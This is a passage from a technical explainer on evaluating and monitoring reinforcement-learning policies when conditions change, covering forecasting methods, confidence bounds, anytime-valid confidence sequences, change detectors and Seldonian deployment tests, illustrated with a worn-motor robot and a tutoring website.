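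OPEN assumes that the target policy's current performance is enough to predict how that performance will change, whichever policy acts next. If the target policy would earn the same return in two environments, the probability of any given change in its performance must be the same in both. The rule governing these changes must also stay the same over time. The toy robot meets both conditions, since a return of 8.87 corresponds to only one level of wear and each run always causes a 1% loss.

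Chandak and colleagues describe a case where the assumption fails, in which an industrial motor degrades without affecting performance until it breaks. Suppose the robot's motor worked perfectly until its 300th run and then failed. After 2,000 days of mostly walking, the robot would have run about 200 times with no loss of return. OPEN would forecast steady performance, but the mostly running policy would break the motor about 111 days later. Counting past runs would be more useful here than collecting any number of return estimates.

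Using several past values relaxes the assumption. If performance rises and falls in a regular cycle, it takes two values to tell whether it is rising or falling. Mixed causes are harder to handle, because a return of 8.9 could come from worn motors or a cold week, and only the effect of the cold is temporary.

The fitted rule also has to hold outside the range of the log. In the 100-day example, the recorded motors lost about 10% of their earning power, but another 100 days of mostly running would leave only 37% of it. If real motors wore faster once they were already worn, the log wouldn't show it.

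### Tests in four simulated environments

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the toy robot and three other simulations. In one, a car climbs a hill and loses acceleration after each episode in proportion to its average speed. Another simulates diabetes treatment, as in the tests of Prognosticator, and its environment changes only from outside causes. In the last, the system routes four air ambulances among 34 zones in a conflict region. The rate of urgent calls rises and falls regardless of what the system does, and the ambulances get slower the more they fly.

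Each log held 2,000 episodes, and the task was to forecast the target policy's performance over the next 200. To find the true value, the researchers copied the environment as it stood at the end of the log and averaged the target policy's performance over 30 simulated futures. They ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of change. The comparison methods were weighted importance sampling on the whole log, the same method on only the last 400 episodes, and weighted Prognosticator.

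Weighted importance sampling on the whole log did well when conditions were constant, but its bias grew as change became faster. Prognosticator followed the trend better, and OPEN did better still, even on the diabetes task, where the extra weighting served no purpose. Chandak and colleagues attribute the diabetes result to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the number of waves in its curve, which they fixed at five throughout. The result therefore supports predicting from recent values rather than from a curve over time, but provides little evidence about handling self-caused change.

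OPEN had lower bias, but when conditions changed quickly, its variance sometimes made its mean squared error high. The logs were also fairly favourable. Except in the toy robot experiment, the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the target policy and random choice, so no single importance ratio could exceed 2.

OPEN produces a forecast without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it as is in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". They add that practitioners may face a hard choice between intervals that assume constant conditions and a method that allows for change but gives no interval.

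### Effects that fade

Other methods assume that the effects of past actions fade over time. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) uses this assumption to shorten the product of ratios, weighting each outcome by the ratios from only the most recent steps.

*Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) covers environments that change both for outside reasons and because of the system's own actions, when the effects of those actions fade. The system chooses between two actions by coin toss at every step, and the paper estimates how much more reward the system would get by always choosing one action than by always choosing the other. For each step, the estimator adds up the rewards from that step and the next k steps, then compares the sums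 that follow the two actions. It needs only the actions and rewards from a single run. Because the sums come from an even mixture of actions, they only approximate the effect of always choosing one, and the approximation gets worse the more the actions alter the environment.

In simulations of a hospital emergency department and of New York taxis, a well-chosen k gave less bias and variance than standard off-policy methods. Johari and colleagues suggest starting at k = 0 and raising k until the estimate changes little compared with its standard error.

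The toy robot breaks their assumption because its wear is permanent. If it chose between running and walking by coin toss each morning, running on fresh motors would beat walking by 2 in same-day returns. Each run would also lower the next day's return by about 0.09, and the return on each day after that by slightly less. Walking would come out ahead only if the window included more than 23 following days. The estimate would keep changing for hundreds of days, while the bound on its variance grows with the square of the window's length.

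*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Uber's food deliveries. A late order can make a customer order less for weeks. The paper's system weights orders by their estimated chance of being late, then compares what customers spend in the weeks after late and punctual orders. Uber's own results are confidential, so the published tests use a simulated market.

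In one test, the market had 25% more couriers. A 28-day experiment that switched the extra couriers on and off every three hours found a gain of 2.44% in customer value, averaged over 200 simulated markets. The true long-run gain was 10.93%. The short experiment measured the reduction in delays accurately, but customers' habits hadn't had time to adjust. Multiplying that reduction by the estimated long-run effect of a delay gave an estimated gain of 10.71%.

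In another test, the accuracy of the forecast depended heavily on the propensities. Dispatching couriers earlier raised customer value by 5.82% in the long run. The system's forecast with a 70-day window was 5.60%, but it was 19.93% when a neural network estimated the chance of a delay, and 76.13% with no correction. Qiu and colleagues built the simulator so that delays are random once the recorded features of an order are known, and they assume that the effect of a delay fades. Real delays may not meet either condition.

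### Environments that respond to the policy

A related field, *performative reinforcement learning*, treats rewards and dynamics as functions of the deployed policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), the environment also depends on its own previous state, so it adjusts slowly to a new policy. The usual approach is to retrain repeatedly until the policy is *stable*, meaning it is the best policy for the environment it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a stable policy may perform worse in the environment it produces than another policy would in its own.

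Suppose the robot always runs, and regular repairs keep its motors at 70% of their earning power. Running then earns 7 a day and walking would earn 5.6, so always running is stable. If the robot always walked, its motors would stay fresh and it would earn 8 a day. But running on fresh motors would earn 10, so always walking isn't stable. Retraining on recent records would therefore lead away from always walking, even though it earns more than always running.

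Unlike motors, which respond only to use, people can also respond to what they expect the system to do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes a policy's value under historical conditions from its value under the conditions it brings about, including other people's strategic responses. It warns that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. On the website, students who come to expect a hint on most visits may stop trying to solve problems by themselves. The old policy gave hints on only one visit in five, so its log would contain little evidence of that habit.

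## Turning estimates into alarms that can be checked at any time

The estimates and forecasts so far have been single numbers, and an overseer can't tell from a single number whether to act. Suppose the website's updated policy, worth 0.71 in week 1, gets an estimate of 0.60 from a later set of visits under the old policy. The gap of 0.11 could easily be noise if there were only 100 visits, because the standard error is then 0.12, but it is very unlikely to be noise with 4,000 visits, when the standard error is 0.02. An alarm therefore needs an interval around the estimate. The overseer will probably check the alarm every day, so the interval also has to stay reliable however often they check.

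### How many episodes a guarantee takes

The simplest guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the average of n independent numbers between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

average − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

On the website, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds 3.5, so b = 3.5. A one-sided 95% margin of 0.05 then requires 3.5² × ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 7,340 visits. In the ten-problem sessions, the largest possible weight is about 276,000, and the same margin would require about 46 trillion sessions.

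The formula uses the largest possible weight, however rarely it occurs. Other bounds use the variance. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes the choice as one between the worst-case weight (Hoeffding-type bounds) and the mean squared weight (Bernstein-type bounds). The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the log. It still includes the largest weight, but divides it by n instead of √n. With continuous actions, there may be no largest weight, so *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives a bound from Cantelli's inequality that needs only a finite mean squared weight. The table shows how much data each method needs for a margin of 0.05 when evaluating the updated policy from the old policy's log.

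| Method | One-problem visits | Ten-problem sessions | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7,340 | 46 trillion | Largest possible weight |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5,600 | 94 million | Largest possible weight and observed variance |
| Cantelli | 19,500 | 93 million | Mean squared weight |
| Normal approximation | 1,640 | 8.4 million | A log long enough for the error to be roughly normal |

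The normal approximation needs far less data than strict intervals because it gives up their guarantee. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead.

If an update raises the share of hints only from 0.2 to 0.25, the largest weight in a ten-problem session is about 9.3, and about 52,000 sessions are enough even with Hoeffding's bound.

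### Capping the weighted returns

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used an empirical Bernstein bound in which a cap on the weighted returns replaces the largest possible weight. They counted every weighted return above the cap as equal to the cap. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. A low cap discards some of the policy's value and a high one widens the margin, so they used a twentieth of the episodes to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

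A test of the method used 100,000 episodes of a simulated car climbing a hill in up to 20 steps. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, although more than a billion was possible. The policy's true value had to lie between 0 and 1, but Hoeffding's 95% lower bound was −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703. Capping the weighted returns gave a lower bound of 0.154.

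A second test used a simulator, trained on real data, of visitors to a large company's website. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. It took 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many episodes in a week or two, but a small site would need years.

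An alarm about a bad policy needs an upper bound on the policy's expected return, but capping gives only a lower bound. The overseer can get an upper bound by applying the same method to 1 minus the return and subtracting the resulting lower bound from 1.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap draws many new logs of the same size from the recorded episodes, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each. The 5th percentile of these estimates is an approximate 95% lower bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) recommends approximate bounds for fields such as robotics, where exact ones can require an impractical amount of data. Its methods bootstrap estimates that use a learned model of the environment, and they needed far less data than importance sampling in its two test tasks.

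The bootstrap can only reuse what the log contains. If a log of a few hundred ten-problem sessions has none with seven or more hints, none of the resampled logs will either, and the interval will be narrow and much too low. A learned model can fill the gap, but then the interval inherits the model's bias. (A variant for forecasts, the wild bootstrap, belongs to the deployment test in the next section.)

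### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

In their website test, Thomas and colleagues calculated a bound after 2 million episodes, collected 3 million more because the guaranteed improvement was small, and then recalculated the bound. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be higher than 5%.

A monitor checks the data far more often than that. If nothing has changed and the owners run a separate 5% test on each week's visits for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93.

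The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is lower when the weekly tests share data, because a run of bad luck then affects several results together. If each test uses the latest four weeks, the chance is roughly 0.75. If each uses every visit since the start, it is about 0.32 for a two-sided test, but it keeps rising towards 1 as long as the owners keep testing. They could divide the 5% level by 52 and use the result each week, but this makes the margins almost twice as wide and gives no protection against false alarms after the year ends.

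A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each visit, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The owners can check the intervals at any time and decide when to stop based on what they see, without weakening this guarantee.

### Betting against a proposed value

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, build such intervals from an imaginary bet. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the updated policy is worth 0.56. Each visit multiplies her wealth by

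1 + λ (wr − 0.56)

where w is the importance weight, r is the reward and λ is the size of her bet, which she sets before the visit. With λ = 0.1, a successful hint multiplies her wealth by 1.294, a successful worked example by 0.982 and a failure by 0.944. The ten visits we used earlier to compare estimators would take her wealth from 1 to 1.23.

If the policy is worth 0.56, wr averages 0.56 and the game is fair. Suppose she stops as soon as her wealth reaches 20. Her average wealth over many games is still at most 1, so she can reach 20 in no more than one game in 20, however long she plays. This is Ville's inequality. If her wealth reaches 20, the owners can reject 0.56 at the 5% level.

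When the true value is 0.71, successful hints are common enough for her wealth to grow, and it has an even chance of reaching 20 within about 300 visits. A single test at a sample size fixed in advance would need about 180 visits for the same chance. Being able to check the result after every visit therefore requires about 120 more visits.

To get an interval, the owners run the bet against every possible value and keep the values against which the sceptic's wealth has never reached 20. For each value, she puts half of her starting wealth on bets that it is too low and half on bets that it is too high. The guarantee holds however she bets, but good bets make the interval shrink faster.

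### Tests of the betting method

Karampatziakis and colleagues add a second bet, that the average weight differs from 1. This bet can't win in the long run, because the true average is 1, but it can reduce noise. When a log happens to contain too many hints, both its average weight and the estimate rise, so opposite bets on the two cancel some of the noise.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 records each, with weights up to 100. With both bets, the share of intervals that contained the true value approached the intended 95% from above. Without the second bet, the intervals were wider than necessary. Their fast version processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds and produced intervals about as narrow as those from a version that calculated the best bets exactly, which took more than four hours.

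Another test compared two policies for recognising handwritten digits, one of which was better by about 0.17. At the 99% level, the method identified the better policy after 657 records collected under the other one. An ordinary experiment needed 440 records, but half of those came from running the new policy, which is a drawback if the new policy is worse. These figures are averages over five runs. The method assumes a fixed behaviour policy and constant conditions, and this test met both assumptions.

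### Changing policies and changing conditions

Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended the method to a behaviour policy that learns. The bet stays fair as long as each weight uses the policy's propensity at that visit. Their version also does not require knowing the largest possible weight.

The doubly robust formula reduces noise, but it could push the sceptic's wealth below zero. If the model predicts a high chance of success and a heavily weighted visit fails, the correction can be a large negative number. Capping the prediction at k/w, where w is the visit's weight and k is a chosen constant, prevents this because the formula then never gives less than −k. In simulations with easily predicted rewards, a larger k gave narrower intervals in long logs and wider ones at the start.

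When conditions change, the policy no longer has a single true value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore construct a confidence sequence for the policy's average value since the start, which remains valid however the value changes from visit to visit. In one simulation, conditions changed abruptly at step 1,000. The sequence that assumes a constant value soon stopped containing the average, while the new one continued to contain it.

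They assume that the change comes from outside the system. If the system's own actions cause some of the change, the intervals still cover the target policy's average value under the conditions that the recorded actions produced. For the robot with worn motors, this would be the value of running on motors that had mostly been used for walking.

### Dropping the weaker policies

An overseer may have several earlier policies to choose from. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, gives each of m candidates a confidence sequence with an error rate of 5%/m. The method drops a candidate when its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. With at least 95% probability, it never drops the best policy, however often the analyst checks the results. The amount of data needed to identify the best policy grows with the inverse square of the performance gap between the best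 and second-best policies, but only with the logarithm of m.

In simulations with ten candidates, Molitor compared this method with an experiment whose size was fixed in advance. On average, the method stopped about 20% sooner when the best policy's lead was 25% larger than the planners had assumed, and 60% to 80% sooner when the lead was two to three times as large as assumed.

Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on reducing the spread of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight candidate policies gave everyone the same treatment. The method dropped two policies, including video training, after about 1,000 users, and another after 4,000. It dropped the policy of doing nothing after about 13,000. Three policies remained at the end, including the two the original study found most effective.

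If the policy in use were among the candidates, its removal from the list would serve as an alarm. But the method assumes that each policy's value stays constant. It would never restore a policy dropped during one school term, even if that policy became the best one in the next.

### How a long average hides a recent fall

Suppose a policy earns 0.71 for 50 weeks and then 0.54 for two. Its average since the start falls only from 0.71 to 0.703. With 4,000 visits a week, Waudby-Smith and colleagues' closed-form sequence would have a margin of about 0.012 by then, too wide to detect the fall. Even without noise, the average would take another 25 weeks to reach 0.65. The interval would be correct throughout, but only for the average since the start.

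The constant-value sequence can be more useful here because it can reveal when its assumption fails. If the policy's value were constant, there would be at least a 95% chance that all the intervals so far had a value in common. When they no longer do, the owners can conclude that something has changed, though the sequence reacts slowly after a long stable period.

A better solution is to start a new sequence every week. Each sequence has its own risk of a false alarm, so the owners have to divide the 5% among the sequences. With 52 sequences a year, the sceptic's wealth has to reach 1,040 instead of 20. Her wealth grows exponentially when the claim is wrong, so this takes only about 2.3 times as many visits.

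### Detectors that look for a change

Change detectors assume that performance was normal until some unknown moment. Researchers usually compare them by how long they run before a false alarm and how long they take to detect a real fall.

The best-known detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose the normal weekly value is 0.71 and each weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.02. Every week, CUSUM subtracts the estimate from 0.70 and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero if it goes negative and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.08. The total tends to fall in normal weeks, but if the value drops by 0.02 and stays there, the total tends to rise by about 0.01 a week. The table compares CUSUM with testing each week separately, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

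| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a fall of 0.02 | Average delay after a fall of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly test at 5% | 20 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| Weekly test at 0.3% | 336 weeks | 25 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| CUSUM | 336 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects the small fall three times as fast as the weekly test but takes slightly longer to detect the large one. For off-policy estimates, the owners should divide each week's gap by that week's standard error. The noise grows as the learner explores less, and without this step it would cause more and more false alarms.

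In long episodes, the pattern of rewards carries information beyond their total. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) gives less weight to noisier steps and allows for correlations between steps. Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both rewards fall by 1. The total falls by only 0.2 standard deviations, but a total that weights each step by the inverse of its variance falls by about one.

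One way to set the alarm threshold is to draw whole episodes at random from a reference log, string them together into simulated runs, and choose the threshold at which 5% of those runs would raise a false alarm. This accounts for repeated checks without assuming that rewards within an episode are independent.

They tested this on three simulated control tasks in which a trained policy stayed fixed while the environment changed. All the detectors had false-alarm rates close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for moving increased, their tests always detected the change, usually within a few episodes. A test on the mean reward, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for changes in several averages) mostly missed it. In the pendulum task, the test on the mean reward failed to detect the change even when the control penalty had tripled.

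Weighting by noise can also give misleading results. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, which interfered with the new tests. When they shortened the pole, the alarm went off even though the average reward had increased. Running the new test alongside the standard ones gave reasonable results in every case.

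These results don't transfer directly to a system that learns. The policy was fixed and the rewards came from running that policy, so each update would require a new reference log. The false-alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes is also high for a busy service. A site with 4,000 episodes a week would have about four false alarms in that time.

### An alarm rule for the website

The website's owners need to know whether the current policy is worse than an alternative, whether conditions have become harder, or whether the logged data are no longer enough to determine either. They can keep the old policy as a fixed baseline and run three checks.

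1. **Log:** Divide the week's visits by the baseline's mean squared weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, a result of at least 1,600 keeps the standard error of the baseline's weekly estimate below 0.025. The owners should calculate the mean squared weight from the two policies' probabilities, not from the logged weights, which can miss the rarest actions. If the result is below 1,600, or the average weight is clearly different from 1, the rule reports that it has no answer.
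2. **Policy:** Bet against the claim that the current policy is at least as good as the baseline. Each visit multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(w − 1)r, where w is the baseline's weight and λ is positive. Raise a policy alarm if the wealth reaches 20, and start again from 1 after each update.
3. **Environment:** Run CUSUM on the baseline's estimated weekly value, measured against its value in a reference period. Divide each gap by its standard error, subtract 0.5 before adding it to the total, and raise an environment alarm when the total passes 4.

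The policy check remains valid when conditions change, because the sceptic can't expect to gain on any visit where the current policy is at least as good as the baseline, however hard the problems are. With weekly updates and a threshold of 20, the owners should expect at most 2.6 false policy alarms a year. They may accept this if a false alarm only means a few days on the old policy, or raise the threshold to 1,040 if the consequences are worse.

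The table applies the rule to three cases with 4,000 visits a week. The first two are the opening examples, where the average reward was misleading. In the third, the site shows worked examples on only 1% of visits, and the success rates are those from week 2, 0.4 and 0.6. The baseline's reference value is 0.56.

| Case | Change in average reward | Equivalent baseline visits | Current policy minus baseline | Baseline minus its reference value | Result |
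|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good update, harder problems | −0.02 | 1,830 | +0.10 | −0.12 | Environment alarm |
| Faulty update, easier problems | +0.15 | 2,710 | −0.03 | +0.18 | Policy alarm |
| Almost no worked examples | +0.04 | 62 | Unknown | Unknown | No answer |

In the first case, the baseline falls by about nine standard errors, so CUSUM raises the alarm in the first week. The owners should keep the update and find out why students are struggling. In the second case, with λ = 0.08, the policy alarm takes about 2,500 visits on average to go off, or between four and five days, even though the average reward has gone up.

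The policy can cause an environment alarm. If students have stopped trying because they expect hints, the baseline's value falls too, and the rule raises the same alarm as it would for a harder textbook. To find out which happened, the owners would have to keep some classes on the old policy long enough for their students' habits to differ from those in other classes.

"No answer" should trigger its own response, because otherwise a monitor that can't detect a problem looks the same as one that has found none. The owners can wait longer or explore more. At the 1% rate, collecting the equivalent of 1,600 baseline visits would take about half a year. Showing worked examples on 5% of visits would shorten this to about five weeks, but would add roughly one wrong answer in every 125 visits.

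## Deciding whether an updated policy may replace the current one

An updated policy must pass a *deployment test* before it replaces the current one, whereas an alarm goes off only after a bad policy has started making decisions. Both use the same kind of bounds, but the test requires evidence in favor of the new policy before it is used, while an alarm leaves the current policy running until there is evidence against it.

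### Proposing on one part of the log and testing on another

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general form for such tests. They call the algorithms that use it *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with any value above zero counting as undesirable, and an acceptable error rate δ. Given a log D, the algorithm a must return a policy a(D) such that

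Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the owners want a new policy to perform at least as well as the baseline, g is the baseline's expected return minus the new policy's.

The algorithm splits the log in two because a policy chosen using some episodes tends to look too good on those episodes. It uses the first part to find a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays in use.

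Suppose the website's owners test their updated policy on visits from week 1. Each visit gives an estimate of the improvement, (w − 1)r, which averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of about 1.06. With 100 test visits and a normal approximation, the estimated improvement must exceed 0.175 to pass at the 5% level, so this good update has only a 41% chance of passing. The chance rises to 88% with 400 visits and to over 99% with 1,000.

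An algorithm that may return a new policy only when it has 95% confidence that the policy is at least as good as the current one must also be allowed to return "no update." Ten visits are too few to give that confidence for any new policy, and if the current policy is already the best available, no amount of data will produce a better one. But returning "no update" is only as safe as the current policy. If the problems get harder and that policy's success rate falls from 0.56 to 0.44, students are left with the lower rate whenever a new policy fails the test.

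### What an error rate of 5% covers

The 5% is a share of possible logs. If the owners could collect the log many times over, at most 5% of the logs would lead them to approve a worse policy. The share of *approved* updates that are worse can be much higher. Suppose 90 of every 100 candidates are very slightly worse than the baseline, and the other ten are better and have an even chance of passing. About 4.5 of the worse candidates and five of the better ones pass, so nearly half of the approved updates are mistakes. (These particular mistakes would be cheap, because candidates that are much worse rarely pass.)

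The 5% also applies to each test separately, so mistakes add up over repeated tests, as false alarms do. A confidence sequence covers repeated checks of one candidate but not tests of a succession of new candidates.

This guarantee depends on its assumptions. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms *quasi-Seldonian* if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed. They also say the framework doesn't prevent harms the user never considered. The basic version assumes the test episodes represent future ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) mentions a 2022 extension that keeps the guarantee valid when the mix of people changes between training and deployment. It also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one trained by another algorithm. The owners could still run the test on an outside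 supplier's policy, but if the policy failed, they could only reject it.

### Testing a forecast

A test that assumes constant conditions can approve the wrong policy. In the earlier five-week example, policy 1 averaged 0.674 and was getting worse, while policy 2 averaged 0.570 and was improving. Suppose policy 2 is the baseline and policy 1 the candidate. If each weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.02, policy 1 needs a lead of about 0.035 in the five-week averages to pass. It leads by 0.104, so it passes, even though its straight-line forecast for week 6 is 0.034 below policy 2's.

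*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) applies the Seldonian test to forecasts. Its method, SPIN, forecasts performance in the same way as the ordinary version of Prognosticator. A candidate passes only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's forecast. The baseline needs a bound because its future performance is also unknown. For a total error rate of 5%, each bound is allowed an error rate of 2.5%.

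Using two separate bounds is cautious because it allows for both errors being at their worst at the same time, which rarely happens. With 1,000 week 1 visits to the website and constant conditions, the candidate would need an estimated lead of 0.107 to pass, compared with 0.055 if the owners tested the difference directly. In this example, the extra caution has about the same effect as throwing away three-quarters of the test data.

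### The wild bootstrap

SPIN needs an interval around each forecast, and the usual bootstrap doesn't suit a series of dated estimates. Each week happened once, so drawing weeks at random with replacement doesn't imitate how the data arose. Shuffling the errors between weeks doesn't work either, because some weeks are much noisier than others when the behaviour policy keeps changing. The *wild bootstrap* leaves each error in its own week and randomises only its sign. For policy 2 in the five-week example, it works like this:

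1. Fit a line to the estimates and record how far each one lies from it. The errors are −0.004, 0.003, 0, 0.007 and −0.006.
2. Toss a coin for each week. Heads keeps the error as it is, and tails reverses its sign.
3. Add the new errors to the fitted line to get an artificial series. If the signs change in weeks 1 and 5, the series is 0.508, 0.540, 0.570, 0.610 and 0.642.
4. Fit a line to the artificial series and forecast week 6 again. The forecast is now 0.675 instead of 0.669.
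5. Divide the change in the forecast by a standard deviation estimated from the artificial series' own errors. This gives 0.0064 / 0.0015, or about 4.2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times (500 in SPIN's tests) and sort the ratios. For the lower bound, multiply the 97.5th percentile by the original forecast's estimated standard deviation and subtract the result from the forecast. The upper bound uses the 2.5th percentile in the same way.

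Five weeks allow 32 combinations of signs but only 16 different series, because week 3 has no error. That is too few to locate a 2.5% tail. If the owners instead used the largest ratio, 5.8, the lower bound would be 0.669 − 5.8 × 0.0062 = 0.633. This is below policy 1's forecast of 0.635, so policy 2 still would not be allowed to replace policy 1.

Chandak and colleagues proved that the intervals contain the true value at the intended rate as the number of episodes grows, but there is no such guarantee for a log of limited length. The proof requires independent episodes and a curve that can represent the real trend. SPIN also relies on Prognosticator's assumptions that change is smooth and comes from outside the system.

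### How often bad updates got through

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender with cyclical rewards, as Prognosticator was. The baseline favours the products that were most rewarding at the start. The experiments compared SPIN with a test based on past averages, which assumes constant conditions, and with a version of SPIN that had no test. The first three rows of the table show how often the policy in use was worse than the baseline, against a target of 5%. The last three show the normalised average improvement over the baseline.

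| | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than baseline: SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Worse than baseline: constant conditions assumed | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Worse than baseline: no test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement: SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement: constant conditions assumed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement: no test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

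The test that assumed constant conditions failed most often when change was slowest, so an overseer can't assume that slow drift makes such a test safe. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the rewards fluctuate more, which widens the intervals. The test then approves fewer updates, and the system falls back on the baseline. When change is slow, the interval is narrow but centred on an out-of-date average. In the five-week example, policy 1 needed a lead of only 0.035 to pass. If both policies' weekly values had swung around the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.15, policy 1 would have needed a lead of about 0.26 and would not have passed.

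When nothing changed, SPIN's improvement was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the simpler test, because its forecasts are noisier than averages. When conditions changed, SPIN's improvement was more than twice that of the simpler test. When they changed fastest, having no test gave about the same average improvement as SPIN, but the policy in use was worse than the baseline almost six times as often.

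SPIN searches for the candidate with the highest lower bound, but searching for the highest forecast gave the same or slightly more improvement at every speed of change, with similar violation rates. The size of the test set had a clearer effect. When only a quarter of the data went to the test, fewer good candidates could pass, and improvement fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 across the three speeds.

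SPIN slightly exceeded its 5% target at the two higher speeds. Possible reasons include the short logs and curves that couldn't match the trend exactly. SPIN also reuses test episodes in later tests, so the tests aren't independent. Chandak and colleagues accept this because using only new episodes would waste data, and they consider the error from reuse negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming constant conditions.

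Chandak and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 combinations of settings per algorithm and speed, instead of reporting the best one, so the figures are closer to what an ordinary user could expect. In a second simulation, of diabetes treatment, SPIN and the simpler test improved performance by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failures near the target. Both environments are simulated, and they warn that real change may look different.

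### Testing for harm as well as return

A policy can earn a higher average reward and still do more harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the Seldonian paper, explains why the common solution of subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward isn't enough. With limited data, a learning algorithm may return a suboptimal policy, which may be harmful despite the penalty.

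More data doesn't help if the objective conflicts with the constraint. The 2017 paper gives the example of a straight line that predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. The line with the smallest average squared error underrates one group by about 0.33 on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, and overrates the other group by the same amount. Infinite data wouldn't change this, because the line pulls every prediction towards the overall average and the two groups have different averages.

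Thomas and colleagues instead measure harm and test for it separately from reward. They tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using policies that set the insulin dose before a meal. They measured harm by the prevalence of low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerously low levels. An ordinary algorithm, which picked the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate, often chose one that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data. Neither algorithm was meant for use on real patients.

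The website's owners could do the same with their existing records, because the same weights apply to any outcome. Suppose students give up on 2% of problems after a worked example and on 4% after a hint. The updated policy would raise the success rate by 0.15, but it would also raise the share of problems they give up on from 2.4% to 3.4%, so it should pass the test for return and fail the test for harm. The owners would then have to choose between looking for another candidate and openly accepting the increase.

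They also need to say how large an increase they would tolerate. If the rule is "no increase at all", a policy that leaves the rate unchanged has a 5% chance of passing, however long the log is. If they tolerate an increase of one percentage point, and students give up on 2.4% of problems after either action, the policy has an even chance of passing with about 1,000 test visits.

### Rare harms

Ruling out a rare harm takes far more data. Suppose hints can cause a serious harm, and the owners want to show with 95% confidence that it would happen on fewer than one visit in 10,000 under the updated policy. They would need about 30,000 visits under that policy with no cases. If they used the old policy's log, they would need about 105,000 visits with no cases, or half a year of records at 4,000 visits a week, because the log contains fewer hints.

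Some tests appear to need much less data, but they can pass a harmful policy. Suppose the true rate is one case per 1,000 hints, or seven per 10,000 visits under the updated policy. A log of 1,000 visits contains about 200 hints and has an 82% chance of containing no cases. If it contains none, the estimated harm and its estimated standard error are both zero. A normal approximation or a bootstrap would then give an upper bound of zero, and the policy would pass with seven times the permitted rate. Bounds that account for the largest possible weight avoid this mistake, but they need about 300,000 harm-free visits (empirical Bernstein) or 1.8 billion (Hoeffding).

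When severe harm is rare, it can help to use a graded measure that also counts milder harm. Low blood sugar is much more common than a diabetic coma, so a few months of records can show whether low blood sugar is increasing. This works only if the common problem and the rare one have the same causes.

### Bounding the worst episodes

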